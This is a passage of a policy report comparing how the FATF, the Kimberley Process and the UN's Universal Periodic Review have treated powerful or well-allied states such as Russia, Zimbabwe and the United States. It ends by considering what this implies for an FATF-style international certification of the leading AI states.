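Russia may have been too powerful to list. Its trade and arms sales give several members reason to avoid a quarrel, and according to the Ukrainian allegations, Russia has exploited this. But its power did not prevent its suspension, a penalty that no weaker member had ever received. Russia has had no seat in the plenary since February 2023, so its own vote cannot have kept it off the lists since then. Its protection must have come from its power, friendly members or the FATF's rules.

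The rules explain much of why Russia was not grey-listed. Its grades comfortably passed every referral test, so the FATF did not refer it automatically. Had there been no war, its absence from the grey list could be explained without favouritism. But the grades do not explain why the nominations did not lead to a listing. If the sources are right about October 2024, members considered listing Russia and could not agree.

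The remaining explanation, that members chose the strongest measure they could agree on, fits the sequence best. They tightened the restrictions twice in 2022, suspended Russia in 2023 and issued a sharper warning in 2024, but went no further. China, India and the other reported opponents of blacklisting were all in the plenary that decided on the suspension, and presumably too few of them objected to block it. Tom Keatinge of RUSI drew a similar conclusion after the October 2024 meeting, calling the FATF "fractured in matters of geopolitics" and urging the United States, the EU and others to rely on their own sanctions (RUSI, *Ukraine rails against decision to exclude Russia from anti-money laundering blacklist*, 2024).

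The same governments might accept suspending Russia but reject listing it because a suspension required almost nothing of the other members. After a blacklisting, every member would have had to make its banks carry out extra checks on Russian business or risk a worse grade on Recommendation 19, which covers high-risk countries. Western governments had already restricted much of their business with Russia, so the new burden would have fallen mostly on countries that still traded with it freely. China, India and South Africa had all declined to impose sanctions.

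Russia's power still matters under this explanation. A member may object to a listing to protect its own trade, but that trade matters to it because Russia is a large economy with oil and weapons to sell. Economic weight can therefore protect a country that makes no threats, as long as the members that depend on it have a say. A poor country with the same war record and grades would give other members much less reason to object. This is an inference, because no such country exists to compare with Russia.

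Russia's partners can keep it off the FATF's lists by withholding consensus. Ukraine's supporters can probably now keep Russia suspended in the same way, if lifting the suspension also needs consensus.

The next evaluation, which Polyakova said Russia expects in 2028, could change this. She said the central bank is taking it very seriously because Russia's trade with friendly countries depends on the result. The evaluation would give Russia its first new effectiveness grades since the invasion. Even if Russia failed the referral tests, a listing would need the consent of some of those friendly countries.

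## How regional allies protected Zimbabwe in the Kimberley Process

Zimbabwe's case shows more clearly than Russia's how much allies alone can protect a state, because Russia also has economic weight. In 2009 Zimbabwe had about 12.5 million people, an economy wrecked by a decade of political crisis, and leaders under American and European sanctions. When a review team recommended suspending it from the Kimberley Process, the certification scheme for rough diamonds, a few friendly governments used the consensus rule to block the suspension. But Zimbabwe's critics could use the same rule, so it could not legally export the diamonds in question for most of the next two years.

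### The review mission and the 2009 plenary

The dispute concerned Marange, a diamond field in eastern Zimbabwe where a rush of unlicensed digging began in 2006. The army took over the field in late 2008 in an operation that caused more than 200 deaths, according to *Time to Rethink the Kimberley Process* (2010), a commentary by Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation. A Kimberley Process review mission visited Zimbabwe from 30 June to 4 July 2009. *Final KP Review Mission Report Calls Zimbabwe to Suspend Self from KP* (Golan, 2009) summarises its findings. The team saw soldiers using civilians to dig illegally and collected first-hand accounts of killings. It found a gap of 470,084 carats in the figures for 2008, equal to 59% of the country's production, and concluded that parts of the government were involved in smuggling. It asked Zimbabwe to suspend itself and the responsible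 committee to consider a suspension of at least six months.

Members discussed the report that November at a plenary in Swakopmund, Namibia. Israel and Canada pushed for suspension, according to Human Rights Watch's *Kimberley Process* (2009), while South Africa, Namibia, Tanzania, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Russia wanted to offer technical help instead. South Africa had taken part in the mission whose advice it now opposed. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Kimberley Process and the Chiadzwa Diamonds in Zimbabwe* finds the plenary's refusal to vote on the case unsurprising because Namibia held the chair that year.

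Zimbabwe's allies changed the consequences of the mission's finding, though not the finding itself. The plenary's *Administrative Decision* (Kimberley Process, 2009) repeats the mission's conclusion that there were "credible indications of significant non-compliance". Instead of suspending Zimbabwe, however, members adopted a work plan developed jointly with its government. The army would leave Marange in phases, with no date set, as private investors moved in and set up their own security. A monitor acceptable to both sides would have to examine and certify every Marange shipment before export. Global Witness (2009), a campaign group, objected that the plan did not mention the army's central role in mining and smuggling, or the abuses.

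### A veto for each side

As in the FATF, deadlock preserved the status quo. Before the plenary, Zimbabwe could export like any other participant, so its allies could protect it simply by refusing to suspend it. Under the work plan, diamonds from Marange had to stay in the country until they were cleared for export, so deadlock now worked against Zimbabwe. Members could not agree on whether it had earned clearance.

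| Meeting | Proposal | Main objectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009, Namibia | Suspend Zimbabwe | South Africa, Namibia, Tanzania, Democratic Republic of Congo, Russia | Work plan; a monitor must certify Marange exports |
| June 2010, Israel | Resume Marange exports | United States, Canada, Australia | Deadlock, then a compromise allowing two auctions |
| November 2010, Israel | Resume exports on agreed terms | Canada, Australia, European Union | Deadlock |
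| June 2011, Democratic Republic of Congo | Resume exports from two operations | United States, Canada, European Union, Israel | The chair authorises exports without consensus |
| November 2011, Democratic Republic of Congo | Resume exports from two operations, and from others once verified | None that held out | Exports resume |

The 2010 deadlock began in June, when the monitor, South African businessman Abbey Chikane, reported that Zimbabwe met the scheme's minimum requirements. Human rights groups were still documenting torture and smuggling, and the Zimbabwean authorities had just arrested Farai Maguwu, a local campaigner, for allegedly giving Chikane false information. Most African members, along with India, China and Russia, wanted to lift the ban.

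The text of the 2009 decision required the monitor to certify each shipment but did not require further agreement among members. Zimbabwe therefore had some grounds to complain that its critics had added a condition. But the critics had good reason to doubt the approval of a monitor whose findings differed so much from everyone else's.

A compromise in July allowed two supervised auctions. According to Crisis Group, Western members gave way only after the Movement for Democratic Change (MDC), President Mugabe's rival and by then his partner in government, joined his party in asking them to. The MDC argued that the country badly needed the money. The August auction sold 900,000 carats for an estimated $46 million, of which the government received $30 million. The September auction sold at least 400,000 more carats.

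At the November plenary, the United States accepted wording that would have allowed exports, but Canada, Australia and the European Union blocked it, according to *Kimberley Process Plenary Again Ends in Stalemate*, a report in the American jewellery trade magazine JCK. "We have not been treated fairly," said Obert Mpofu, Zimbabwe's mines minister.

In 2011 the chair passed to Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which had opposed suspension. He soon told Zimbabwe that it could sell Marange diamonds without supervision. Western members rejected this, and African producers led by South Africa then boycotted a meeting of the group that monitors compliance, according to VOA Zimbabwe's *Lack Of Consensus on Zimbabwe Diamonds Fractures Kimberley Membership*. On 23 June, at the end of a meeting in Kinshasa, Yamba issued a notice endorsing immediate exports from two operations, Marange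 Resources and Mbada.

The notice could not force anyone to buy, because participants enforce the scheme through their own customs and criminal laws, and each importing government decides which certificates to honour. The Los Angeles Times' *Zimbabwe diamond export ban ends, despite objections* reported that the US State Department said exports should not proceed until members reached consensus. JCK reported that Israel's diamond controller said the country would not accept the stones, and that the diamond company De Beers advised its clients to be cautious. The two sides' positions were fairly close by this time. Canada's foreign minister, John Baird, was still willing to see exports from two mines under supervision and credible monitoring.

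Members finally settled the matter on 1 November 2011, again in Kinshasa. Core Sector Communique's *World Diamond Council welcomes agreement in Kinshasa enabling export of rough diamonds* (2011) reports that the two operations Yamba had named could export at once, and that other Marange mines could follow once a monitoring team had verified them. The World Diamond Council, which represents the industry in the scheme, called the deal a real milestone. A coalition of campaign groups that had boycotted the meeting said in a statement published by Global Witness that the scheme had thrown away its main leverage, because exports no longer depended on Zimbabwe's carrying out the 2009 work plan. The army was still deeply involved in mining, and small-scale miners still could not work legally.

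The allies therefore protected Zimbabwe only partially. The restriction on Marange lasted two years, or nearly two and a half if it began in June 2009, as Human Rights Watch (2011) reports. The two auctions sold little more than a fifth of Marange's annual output of about six million carats. At the August price of roughly $51 a carat, a full year's output would have been worth about $300 million. The restriction probably hurt the treasury more than it hurt the soldiers, since smuggling into Mozambique, which was outside the scheme, continued throughout.

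A suspension would have been worse for Zimbabwe because it would have covered the country's whole diamond trade, including two smaller mines that complied with the rules. Crisis Group calls a ban on a single field an innovation for the scheme. The critics wanted a tougher restriction but could only keep the existing one in place, and their numbers fell as first the United States and then the others accepted some form of export.

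### Why the allies objected

Regional loyalty is the obvious explanation. Four of the five states that opposed suspension belong, like Zimbabwe, to the Southern African Development Community, which had helped broker Zimbabwe's power-sharing agreement the year before. Zimbabwean troops had also fought for the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo in the late 1990s. But African states were divided at first. Liberia, which had suffered a war financed by diamonds, supported suspension, as Human Rights Watch noted in an article on South Africa's role.

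Some of the allies also had money at stake. South African companies owned half of each of the two joint ventures allowed to mine Marange from November 2009, the month of the plenary. A Chinese firm joined a third venture. By 2011 five companies from South Africa, China and the United Arab Emirates were operating there, and all three countries sat on the group that monitored Zimbabwe's compliance. An Indian company bought 83% of the diamonds at the first auction, and India had been among the members that wanted the ban lifted. But these interests do not explain Tanzania's position, and South Africa's interests were mixed. Human Rights Watch argued that smuggled Marange stones were mingling with South African ones and endangering that country's diamond trade.

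The allies may also have seen suspension as another Western sanction. The United States, the European Union, Canada and Australia all had sanctions on Zimbabwe's leaders, and each blocked exports from Marange at some point. A government that considered those sanctions unjust would be unlikely to want a technical body to extend them. The appeal from the Movement for Democratic Change made this view more respectable, because the party had been the main victim of the political violence that led to many of the sanctions.

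The allies' best argument came from the scheme's founding text, which defines conflict diamonds as only those that fund rebels. At Marange, the government's own army committed the violence. "At present there are no conflict diamonds in Zimbabwe," the Russian delegation said in 2009, and under that definition it was right. Crisis Group, a critic of Mugabe's government, agreed that the Marange stones did not fit the definition. It concluded that the scheme had no legal basis for banning them and had to rely on Zimbabwe's consent.

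That argument deals with the killings but not the smuggling. Every participant must also have internal controls good enough to keep conflict diamonds out of its exports, and the mission had found that Zimbabwe's controls failed to capture all of Marange's production. The scheme's guidelines listed suspension among the possible responses. The allies had joined a decision that found "significant non-compliance", so they can't have thought Zimbabwe was following the rules.

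Zimbabwe's allies could reply that the controls exist only to keep rebel diamonds out, and that weak controls do little harm in a country with no rebels. This is a fair reading of the scheme's purpose. But weak controls can let other countries' rebel diamonds into the legal trade along with the country's own stones, and the scheme had already punished one government for allowing this.

### Two countries that did lose their place

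The Republic of Congo, the smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic of Congo, joined the Kimberley Process in 2003. The next year, a review mission led by South Africa found that it was exporting about 100 times as many diamonds as it was estimated to produce, IDEX Online reported. Most had presumably come from elsewhere. On 9 July 2004 the scheme's Canadian chair removed the Republic of Congo from the list of participants. The United Nations' *Letter dated 24 November 2004 from the Permanent Representative of Canada* (2004), the official account, gives the reason as "significant non-compliance", the same words that the plenary later used about Zimbabwe.

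The same finding led to removal in one case and a work plan in the other. Procedure explains part of the difference. In 2004 the scheme had no settled way of dealing with a participant that broke the rules, and the chair acted more than three months before the next plenary, where an ally could have objected. That October, members assigned a committee to advise on such cases. The Christian Science Monitor's *Diamond trade cleans up* warned at the time that later chairs might be less aggressive than Canada. In 2011 Yamba went further than being less aggressive, acting on his own initiative as chair to free Zimbabwe's exports. Canada then declared that he had broken the rules.

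Regional states gained from the Republic of Congo's removal from the Kimberley Process, whereas some of them stood to lose from Zimbabwe's suspension. Diamonds were being smuggled out of Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo through the Republic of Congo, and both countries lost revenue as a result. After the scheme tightened compliance in the region in the summer of 2004, official exports from the Democratic Republic of Congo rose by $20 million a month.

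The Kimberley Process suspended the Central African Republic in May 2013, two months after rebels overthrew its government. Unlike in Zimbabwe, the violence in the diamond areas fitted the definition, and JCK reported that no participant objected. The Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on the Central African Republic* (2013), a notice from the South African chair, names 19 participants that supported the decision, including South Africa, Tanzania, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Russia, four of the five states that had opposed suspending Zimbabwe.

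This supports the allies' textual argument. They were willing to suspend a poor African state when rebels were involved, so they did not oppose all suspensions. But the country's government had just fallen to rebels, which also left it with few governments to defend it, and we cannot separate the two explanations from this case. The country did not return fully to the scheme until Kimberley Process (2024) announced its readmission, more than eleven years later.

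All three countries were participants when the scheme acted against them, so participation alone did not protect a state. Unlike the other two, Zimbabwe had committed allies, a large new diamond field that foreign companies wanted to mine, and an army that was not fighting rebels. The allies were necessary, because without an objection the mission's recommendation would probably have been adopted. It is less clear whether they would have objected for a country with no diamonds worth buying.

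The Kimberley Process's definition of conflict diamonds favors states with strong armies. It covers only diamonds that rebels use to fund wars against governments, so a government that can keep rebels away from its mines can commit abuses there, or spend its diamond revenue on a war abroad, without coming under the definition. Zimbabwe benefited from this in 2009, and Russia, a much more powerful state, has benefited since 2022.

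### Russian diamonds

Russia produced about 30% of the world's rough diamonds in 2021, nearly all of them through Alrosa, which the state partly owns. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine, the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States asked the Kimberley Process to discuss whether these diamonds were paying for the war. A draft agenda for the June meeting in Botswana set aside an hour for it. Russia, Belarus, the Central African Republic, Kyrgyzstan and Mali objected, and the item came off the agenda, according to letters described in BusinessLIVE's *Russia blocks effort to redefine ‘conflict diamonds’ at Botswana meeting* (2022).

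Russia's delegate wrote that the war was "absolutely beyond the scope" of the scheme, and the other four governments made similar arguments. As in Zimbabwe's case, the scheme's text supported their position. All four also had political reasons to help Russia, which they had backed in recent votes at the United Nations. Russian military contractors were fighting for Mali's government, and Russia had been working to lift the rest of the embargo on the Central African Republic.

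None of these four allies is powerful, but under a consensus rule any one of them could block a decision. Which allies can protect a state depends on who belongs to the body judging it. None of the four has a seat in the FATF plenary, which may be part of the reason the FATF could suspend Russia the following year while the Kimberley Process could not even discuss it.

Ukraine also proposed letting members vote by majority to expel a participant that infringed another's sovereignty. That would have removed the veto in cases like Russia's, but members that benefit from a veto have little reason to give it up. Russia has been treated more leniently than Zimbabwe, which members at least investigated and found non-compliant. According to Global Witness, a review mission needs the consent of the country concerned, so Russia could refuse one.

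### The failed redefinition of 2025

A broader definition of conflict diamonds would remove the textual defence, and members have tried several times to agree on one. The attempt in 2019 failed, and another came close to succeeding at the plenary in Dubai in November 2025. *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds* (Parker, 2025) reports that the text proposed in Dubai covered violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military companies and other non-state groups. It did not cover regular armies or police, so it would have left out both the soldiers at Marange and Russia's army in Ukraine.

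Thirty countries supported the new definition of conflict diamonds, including every African state that attended, according to the chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem of the United Arab Emirates. Australia, Canada, the European Union, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain blocked it. An association of African producers named the six in Rapaport's *African Group Names Countries That Blocked New Conflict-Diamond Definition* (2025). The United States, once a leading critic of Zimbabwe, did not attend.

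The six wanted the definition of conflict diamonds to include violence by states, according to *Kimberley Process* (2025) from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The service also complained that the meeting had again been unable to discuss Russia's diamonds. African producers answered that the broader definition would infringe their sovereignty. The World Diamond Council added that the scheme was not a political or security body and could not judge what states do.

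Each side had a point. A definition that exempts governments would have let Zimbabwe off in 2009 and would let Russia off now. But the blocked text would have protected some mining communities from armed groups that the present definition does not cover, and blocking it did nothing to restrain Russia. Hans Merket, a researcher in the scheme's civil society coalition, told JCK that the attempt to change the definition was "a lost cause" from the start because the EU would never accept a new one from a scheme that still certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free.

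The veto has also hampered routine business. Earlier in 2025 Israel had blocked Qatar's bid to chair the scheme, and the Dubai plenary ended with no chair for 2026, though India eventually took the post. At the 2026 plenary in New Delhi, members agreed on a budget, funding for the secretariat and a future chair, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). They did not agree on a new definition of conflict diamonds. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that when the meeting closed on 4 December 2026, the civil society coalition said participants still could not agree even to acknowledge concerns about Russian diamonds.

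## Powerful states under other international reviews

In the FATF and the Kimberley Process, a few friendly governments can protect a state by withholding consensus. In the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), governments examine one another's human rights records at the United Nations. A state's friends cannot block criticism there, because each government makes its own recommendations without needing the others' agreement. Each government also makes them under its own name, so favouritism is easier to measure than in the FATF, where assessors and governments settle most disagreements in private. But the UPR has no penalty for a state that does badly, or for one that stays away, as the United States did in 2025 and 2026.

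### How governments review each other's human rights

The UPR dates from 2006, when the UN replaced its Commission on Human Rights with a Human Rights Council of 47 states. Kofi Annan, then secretary-general, had complained that governments sought seats on the old commission "to protect themselves against criticism or to criticize others". He hoped a peer review of every country would be less selective, as Terman and Voeten (2017) recount in *The relational politics of shame*, a statistical study of the reviews.

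All 193 UN members are reviewed every four to five years. A country submits a report on itself, and the UN secretariat adds information from other sources. Campaign groups may send in evidence, but only governments can make recommendations at the session. The country under review has 70 minutes to speak, and the others share 140. In the period that Terman and Voeten studied, each of the other speakers had three minutes, so about 46 governments could speak if all used their full time.

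The country must then declare which recommendations it supports. The rest are "noted", in the UN's term. Three governments chosen by lot compile the report. The country then has about four and a half years before its next review to act on the recommendations it supported. The review produces no grade and no list of failing countries.

### Friends make gentler critics

Terman and Voeten analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions, which covered 192 countries in the first cycle of reviews and 112 in the second. They scored the severity of each recommendation from 1 to 3. Praise or a request to share best practices scored 1, general encouragement scored 2, and a demand that the country change its behaviour, for instance by abolishing the death penalty, scored 3. Countries accepted 96% of the recommendations that scored 1, 84% of those that scored 2 and 56% of those that scored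 3.

A good FATF grade may reflect either leniency or good compliance, which is the main problem with statistics on those grades. The UPR data avoid this problem because dozens of governments comment on the same country on the same day. If its rivals demand an end to torture while its friends congratulate it on its progress, the country's record cannot explain the difference.

Terman and Voeten also had the measures of alliance that the FATF studies lacked. They had data on which governments had military pacts, traded arms or gave each other aid, and they measured political closeness by how similarly two governments voted in the UN General Assembly. Their model accounted for stable differences between countries and for governments' choice of whether to speak at all, which they did in only a quarter of the possible pairings. The table shows how each relationship affected the reviewing government's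 severity and the chance that the reviewed country would accept a given recommendation. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| The reviewing government | Change in severity, on a scale of 1 to 3 | Change in chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Votes more like the reviewed country (by one standard deviation) | −0.13* | +6 points* |
| Has a military alliance with it | −0.04* | +1 point |
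| Buys arms from it | −0.08 | Not estimated |
| Sells arms to it | −0.03 | +5 points* |
| Sends it a tenth of all the aid it gives | −0.08* | Not estimated |
| Belongs to the same region | −0.04* | −2 points* |

A drop of 0.13 is equivalent to 13 of every 100 recommendations moving one step down the scale, for example from a demand to an encouragement. For military allies, the equivalent is 4 in 100. These effects are modest, but the gap reaches about 0.4 of a point when governments are three standard deviations apart politically.

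Terman and Voeten found that states still criticised their partners, counting 1,454 recommendations of the most severe kind from one military ally to another and 339 from arms exporters to their customers. They also found no sign of a simple exchange of favours. Governments facing their own review in the same year spoke more often, but they were no more lenient than usual.

### Does power protect a state, or only friendship?

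Terman and Voeten controlled for stable differences between the countries under review. This makes their results convincing, but it limits what they can show about great powers because it also removes the effects of size, wealth and anything else that changes slowly. If every government were a little more lenient with the United States than its record deserved, their model would not detect it.

Governments can do favours for their friends in a review, and a weak state can have friends too. Of the 64 governments that spoke at Tunisia's 2008 review, more than 50 used their time to congratulate it. Japan, which gave it aid, called it a model of democracy. France, its former colonial ruler and also a donor, avoided the subjects of torture and freedom of expression. Tunisia was a small authoritarian state that had good relations with many governments, much as Zimbabwe did with its neighbours.

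Governments that bought arms from the country under review were gentler with it, by 0.08 or 0.09 of a point depending on the model, which suggests they did not want to annoy their supplier. The effect is significant at the 5% level only when the model leaves out political closeness. Dependence on aid had no reliable effect. Recipients were gentler with their donors in one model and harsher in the other, and neither result was distinguishable from chance. An African diplomat had told an earlier researcher that he would think twice before criticising Western donors such as the United States and Britain. These results neither confirm nor rule out that such caution is general.

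Holding a seat on the Council made almost no difference to how severely other states treated a country in the UPR. This is consistent with the rules, since a Council member cannot block anyone's recommendation, whereas a seat in the FATF or the Kimberley Process lets a government object to decisions.

There is also evidence that a country's record matters. *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* (Cox, 2019) compared the recommendations countries received with an independent dataset on their human rights performance. States with worse records generally received more recommendations, whatever their region. Studies of the FATF mostly lack an independent measure like this. Still, the number of recommendations is a crude measure of strictness, because ten polite suggestions can put less pressure on a state than one demand to release political prisoners.

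Governments can also be lenient in their choice of subject. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), which Terman wrote with Joshua Byun, also uses UPR data. It finds that governments tend to criticise adversaries on matters that threaten the target regime's power and legitimacy, and raise safer topics with friends. A friend might make a firm demand about school enrolment and say nothing about rigged elections, and the severity scale would count that as tough criticism.

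### Why a powerful state can ignore more of the criticism

Countries receive less criticism from friendly governments but are more likely to accept it. They were eight percentage points more likely to accept the most severe recommendations from a government whose voting record was one standard deviation closer to their own, and six or seven points more likely to accept them from a government that supplied them with arms. Terman and Voeten argue that a country can dismiss an enemy's complaint as propaganda, but a partner's complaint may be a warning that the partnership is at risk.

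If they are right, the same criticism puts less pressure on a great power than on a weak state. Suppose that police beat prisoners in both Magna, an invented great power, and Parva, a small island economy that buys its patrol boats from Magna. If each country recommends that the other stop the beatings, Parva will feel more pressure to accept, because Magna could refuse to sell it more boats and Parva has no comparable leverage over Magna.

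Acceptance rates may also be higher because friendly governments ask in advance what the country is prepared to do and then recommend exactly that. Terman and Voeten compared recommendations of equal severity within eight broad subject areas, but a friend could still choose an easy request within an area such as justice. The later finding that friends choose safer topics makes this explanation more plausible. If it is correct, some of the apparent influence of friends only reflects this preparation.

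Countries also do not always carry out the recommendations they accept. UPR Info, an organisation in Geneva that monitors the reviews, calculated that about halfway to their next review, countries had wholly or partly carried out 48% of the recommendations they had accepted, compared with 19% of those they had not accepted. Countries presumably accept what they already intend to do, so the gap does not show that accepting a recommendation causes a government to act. Carraro (2019) similarly objects in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights* that UPR Info's studies do not account for other influences on governments.

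### Government reviewers and independent experts

Carraro compared the UPR with the UN's treaty bodies, committees of independent experts that each monitor one of the main human rights treaties. The two procedures are otherwise much alike. In both, a state reports on itself, the secretariat adds other information, and the reviewers recommend improvements. The comparison therefore gives some idea of what changes when experts replace governments as reviewers.

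Carraro held 40 interviews and ran an online survey of people who take part in the UN's Universal Periodic Review (UPR) and treaty body reviews, as reviewers or on behalf of the states under review. They thought that the treaty bodies were better at giving an accurate picture of a country and helping governments learn, and that the UPR was particularly good at putting pressure on states. Her doctoral thesis, *A double-edged sword*, reports that participants often perceived the UPR as unfair to certain groups of states.

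These are opinions, and officials whose countries have been criticized have reasons to call the process unfair, but their views fit the statistical results. A recommendation from another government carries force because of that government's relationship with the country under review, but the same relationship gives the government a reason to hold back. A committee of experts has no trade or alliance to protect or use as leverage.

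Governments still have a role in expert review. The states that have joined a treaty elect its committee, and a state that has not joined does not report to it. The experts agree on their recommendations by consensus, whereas a UPR recommendation belongs only to the government that made it. A state under expert review also has no formal opportunity to choose which recommendations it supports. Leiden University's *When recommendations collide*, a summary of research based on 22 interviews, notes that the two systems often cover the same issues and occasionally give a country contradictory advice. The government could then follow whichever recommendation suits it better.

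### The American boycott

For most of the UPR's history, every country took part. Israel missed its review in early 2013 in protest at what it called bias against it, but attended a rescheduled one nine months later. The United States has now missed two scheduled review dates.

The Trump administration withdrew the United States from the Human Rights Council in 2025, but the country was still subject to Universal Periodic Review. Northeastern University School of Law's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025) reports that the administration announced in August that it would boycott its review session. It submitted no national report and sent nobody to Geneva on 7 November. Human Rights Watch's *US Skips UN Periodic Rights Review* (2025) notes that every UN member had been reviewed since the process began.

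The Council responded the same day by adopting a decision on "non-cooperation" without a vote, according to the United Nations' record of the meeting. It urged the United States to resume cooperation and moved the country's review to November 2026, or sooner if possible. The decision carried no direct consequences, according to Bernama's *US Refuses To Take Part In UN Review Of Its Human Rights Record*. China's representative complained of a "lack of respect for the UPR mechanism", and Cuba's said the American government was afraid of the result (NDTV, *US fails to appear for its mandatory UN human rights review*).

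The United States again sent no representative to its UN Human Rights Council review on 10 November 2026. A State Department spokesperson said that "we give no credibility to the agency" and accused it of failing to condemn the worst violators, according to *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN Human Rights Council review* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The Council says it cannot hold a review if the country sends no representative. Other governments had prepared questions about the death penalty and restrictions on abortion, but no American representative was there to take them.

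Xinhua's *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026) reports that the Council postponed the review itself until January 2027. EconoTimes' *U.S. Skips U.N. Human Rights Review for Second Straight Year* (2026), summarising a report by the American broadcaster NPR, says instead that UN officials put off discussing how to respond until early in the new year. Either way, the United States has faced no penalty so far.

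Campaign groups want a firmer response. The International Service for Human Rights' statement *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026) asks Council members to place the United States under tighter scrutiny. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) calls for consequences, but neither the group nor the Council has a ready-made sanction to invoke. The American Civil Liberties Union and its allies asked the UN human rights chief to present an update on rights in the United States early in 2027, which would at least put some criticism on record without American consent. Rights groups also wanted the review to go ahead in the country's absence. According to EconoTimes, UN insiders worried that this might encourage other governments to stay away too.

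The boycott is poor evidence that the Council favours powerful states. The Council rescheduled Israel's review after one absence and did the same for the United States. But Israel is a close American ally, and no state without power or a powerful ally has ever refused to attend. The Council might treat such a state more harshly, or it might have no penalty to impose there either.

The episode does show that equal rules can give unequal results. A small country that relies on foreign aid has some reason to fear what donors will think if it refuses to attend, while the United States has less to fear from other governments' disapproval. Eric Tistounet, a former secretary of the Council, told the Associated Press that if the predominant global power does not show up, "then you are in big trouble".

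The same administration did not boycott the FATF, and the Treasury was publicising the result of the US evaluation four days before the seat in Geneva was empty for the second time. The State Department's complaint about the Council's politics may fully explain the difference, since the administration has no similar complaint about the FATF, which the United States helped to found and whose standards it urges on others. But refusing would also have been riskier at the FATF, where a country that holds up publication of its evaluation can face review by the ICRG.

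### How the review designs compare

| Review | Who writes the assessment | What becomes public | Main penalty and how members decide on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Experts from several governments, with the secretariat | A full report with 51 grades | Public listing, by consensus |
| Kimberley Process | A team from governments, industry and civil society | Plenary decisions | Suspension, normally by consensus |
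| Universal Periodic Review | Each government, separately | All recommendations and who made them | None |
| UN treaty bodies | Committees of independent experts | The committee's recommendations | None |

A state's friends can object to a penalty in the FATF and the Kimberley Process, but in the UPR they can only speak more gently and take up some of the 140 minutes, while its rivals remain free to use their own time. Even North Korea makes recommendations in the UPR, and it saves its harshest ones mainly for governments that are politically distant from it. A great power is therefore more exposed to open criticism there than in a body whose members have to agree on every word, though much of that criticism will come from governments whose opinion it can safely disregard.

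The absence of a penalty probably makes governments more willing to criticize. A government that calls on the United States to end executions does not have to restrict its own trade if the United States ignores the call. Blacklisting Russia, by contrast, would have burdened FATF members' own banks. If sanctions were added to the UPR, governments could try to block them, and a few allies might be enough to succeed unless the Council could impose sanctions by majority.

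Publishing who said what allows outsiders to discover favouritism, as Terman and Voeten did, but it also lets the country under review see whom to reward or blame. Anonymous reviewers might be franker with a powerful state, but the public would have to trust them without knowing whether they were that state's allies.

None of this helps if the state refuses to take part. The UPR cannot proceed without the country concerned, and a Kimberley Process mission needs its consent, so a government willing to bear the embarrassment can stop either one. The FATF's rule on unpublished evaluations gives members a way to respond, though listing the country would still need consensus.

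## What the evidence implies for reviewing the leading AI states

A money launderer can use almost any country that has banks, so the FATF has good reason to examine small islands as well as large economies. By contrast, only a few countries can develop the most advanced AI systems, so an AI review that was strict with small states and gentle with the two leading ones would miss most of the activity that matters.

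### How few states develop frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which could pose serious risks to public safety. Training them takes enormous computing power, so where that power is located roughly indicates who can build them. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States, about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18% to all other countries combined. In a chart on Dror Poleg's website, drawn from Epoch AI's database of notable models and updated in August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

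Some published figures are older than their publication dates suggest. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the United States had roughly 75% and China 15% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers. Epoch AI gave the same split for May 2025.

The two leading states are far from equal. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the United States depends on Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

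### Proposals that borrow from the FATF

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country had put international safety rules into law and could enforce them. It would probably also check whether the country's regulatory system achieved a defined set of outcomes, as the FATF does with its 11 outcomes. The rules might require licences for training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, for the companies that train such models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would supervise their own companies, and the organisation could monitor companies in countries that lacked the staff. The scheme would not cover military AI.

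The penalty for failing would be loss of trade. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell it chips and other inputs. This is modeled on aviation, where a UN agency publishes audits of how well each country oversees its airlines, and the American regulator can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that oversight falls short.

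Such a ban would be a severe threat to Parva, the invented small island economy, which would lose its chips and its customers. Other countries would barely be affected. A ban against the United States would do much of its harm to the countries imposing it. They would have to give up American models and everything made with them, and if they shunned Chinese AI as well, they would have only the remaining 18% or so of recent computing power. Taiwan could in principle refuse to make chips for American companies, but it would be very unlikely to do so over a failed review because it relies on American weapons for its defence.

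China is more exposed, because it still needs foreign chips. But the United States already restricts chip exports to China, and Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips. China could pass every test and still get none, so the threat of refusal gives it little reason to comply. Smugglers also evade the export restrictions. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power.

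Trager and colleagues suggest making the penalty more reliable by requiring a country to write the trade bans into its own law before it can be certified. Enforcement would then happen by default, and members would have to act together to stop it, whereas under the FATF's consensus rule they have to act together to impose a penalty. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key state left, others might follow, and the scheme could lose its automatic penalties or collapse.

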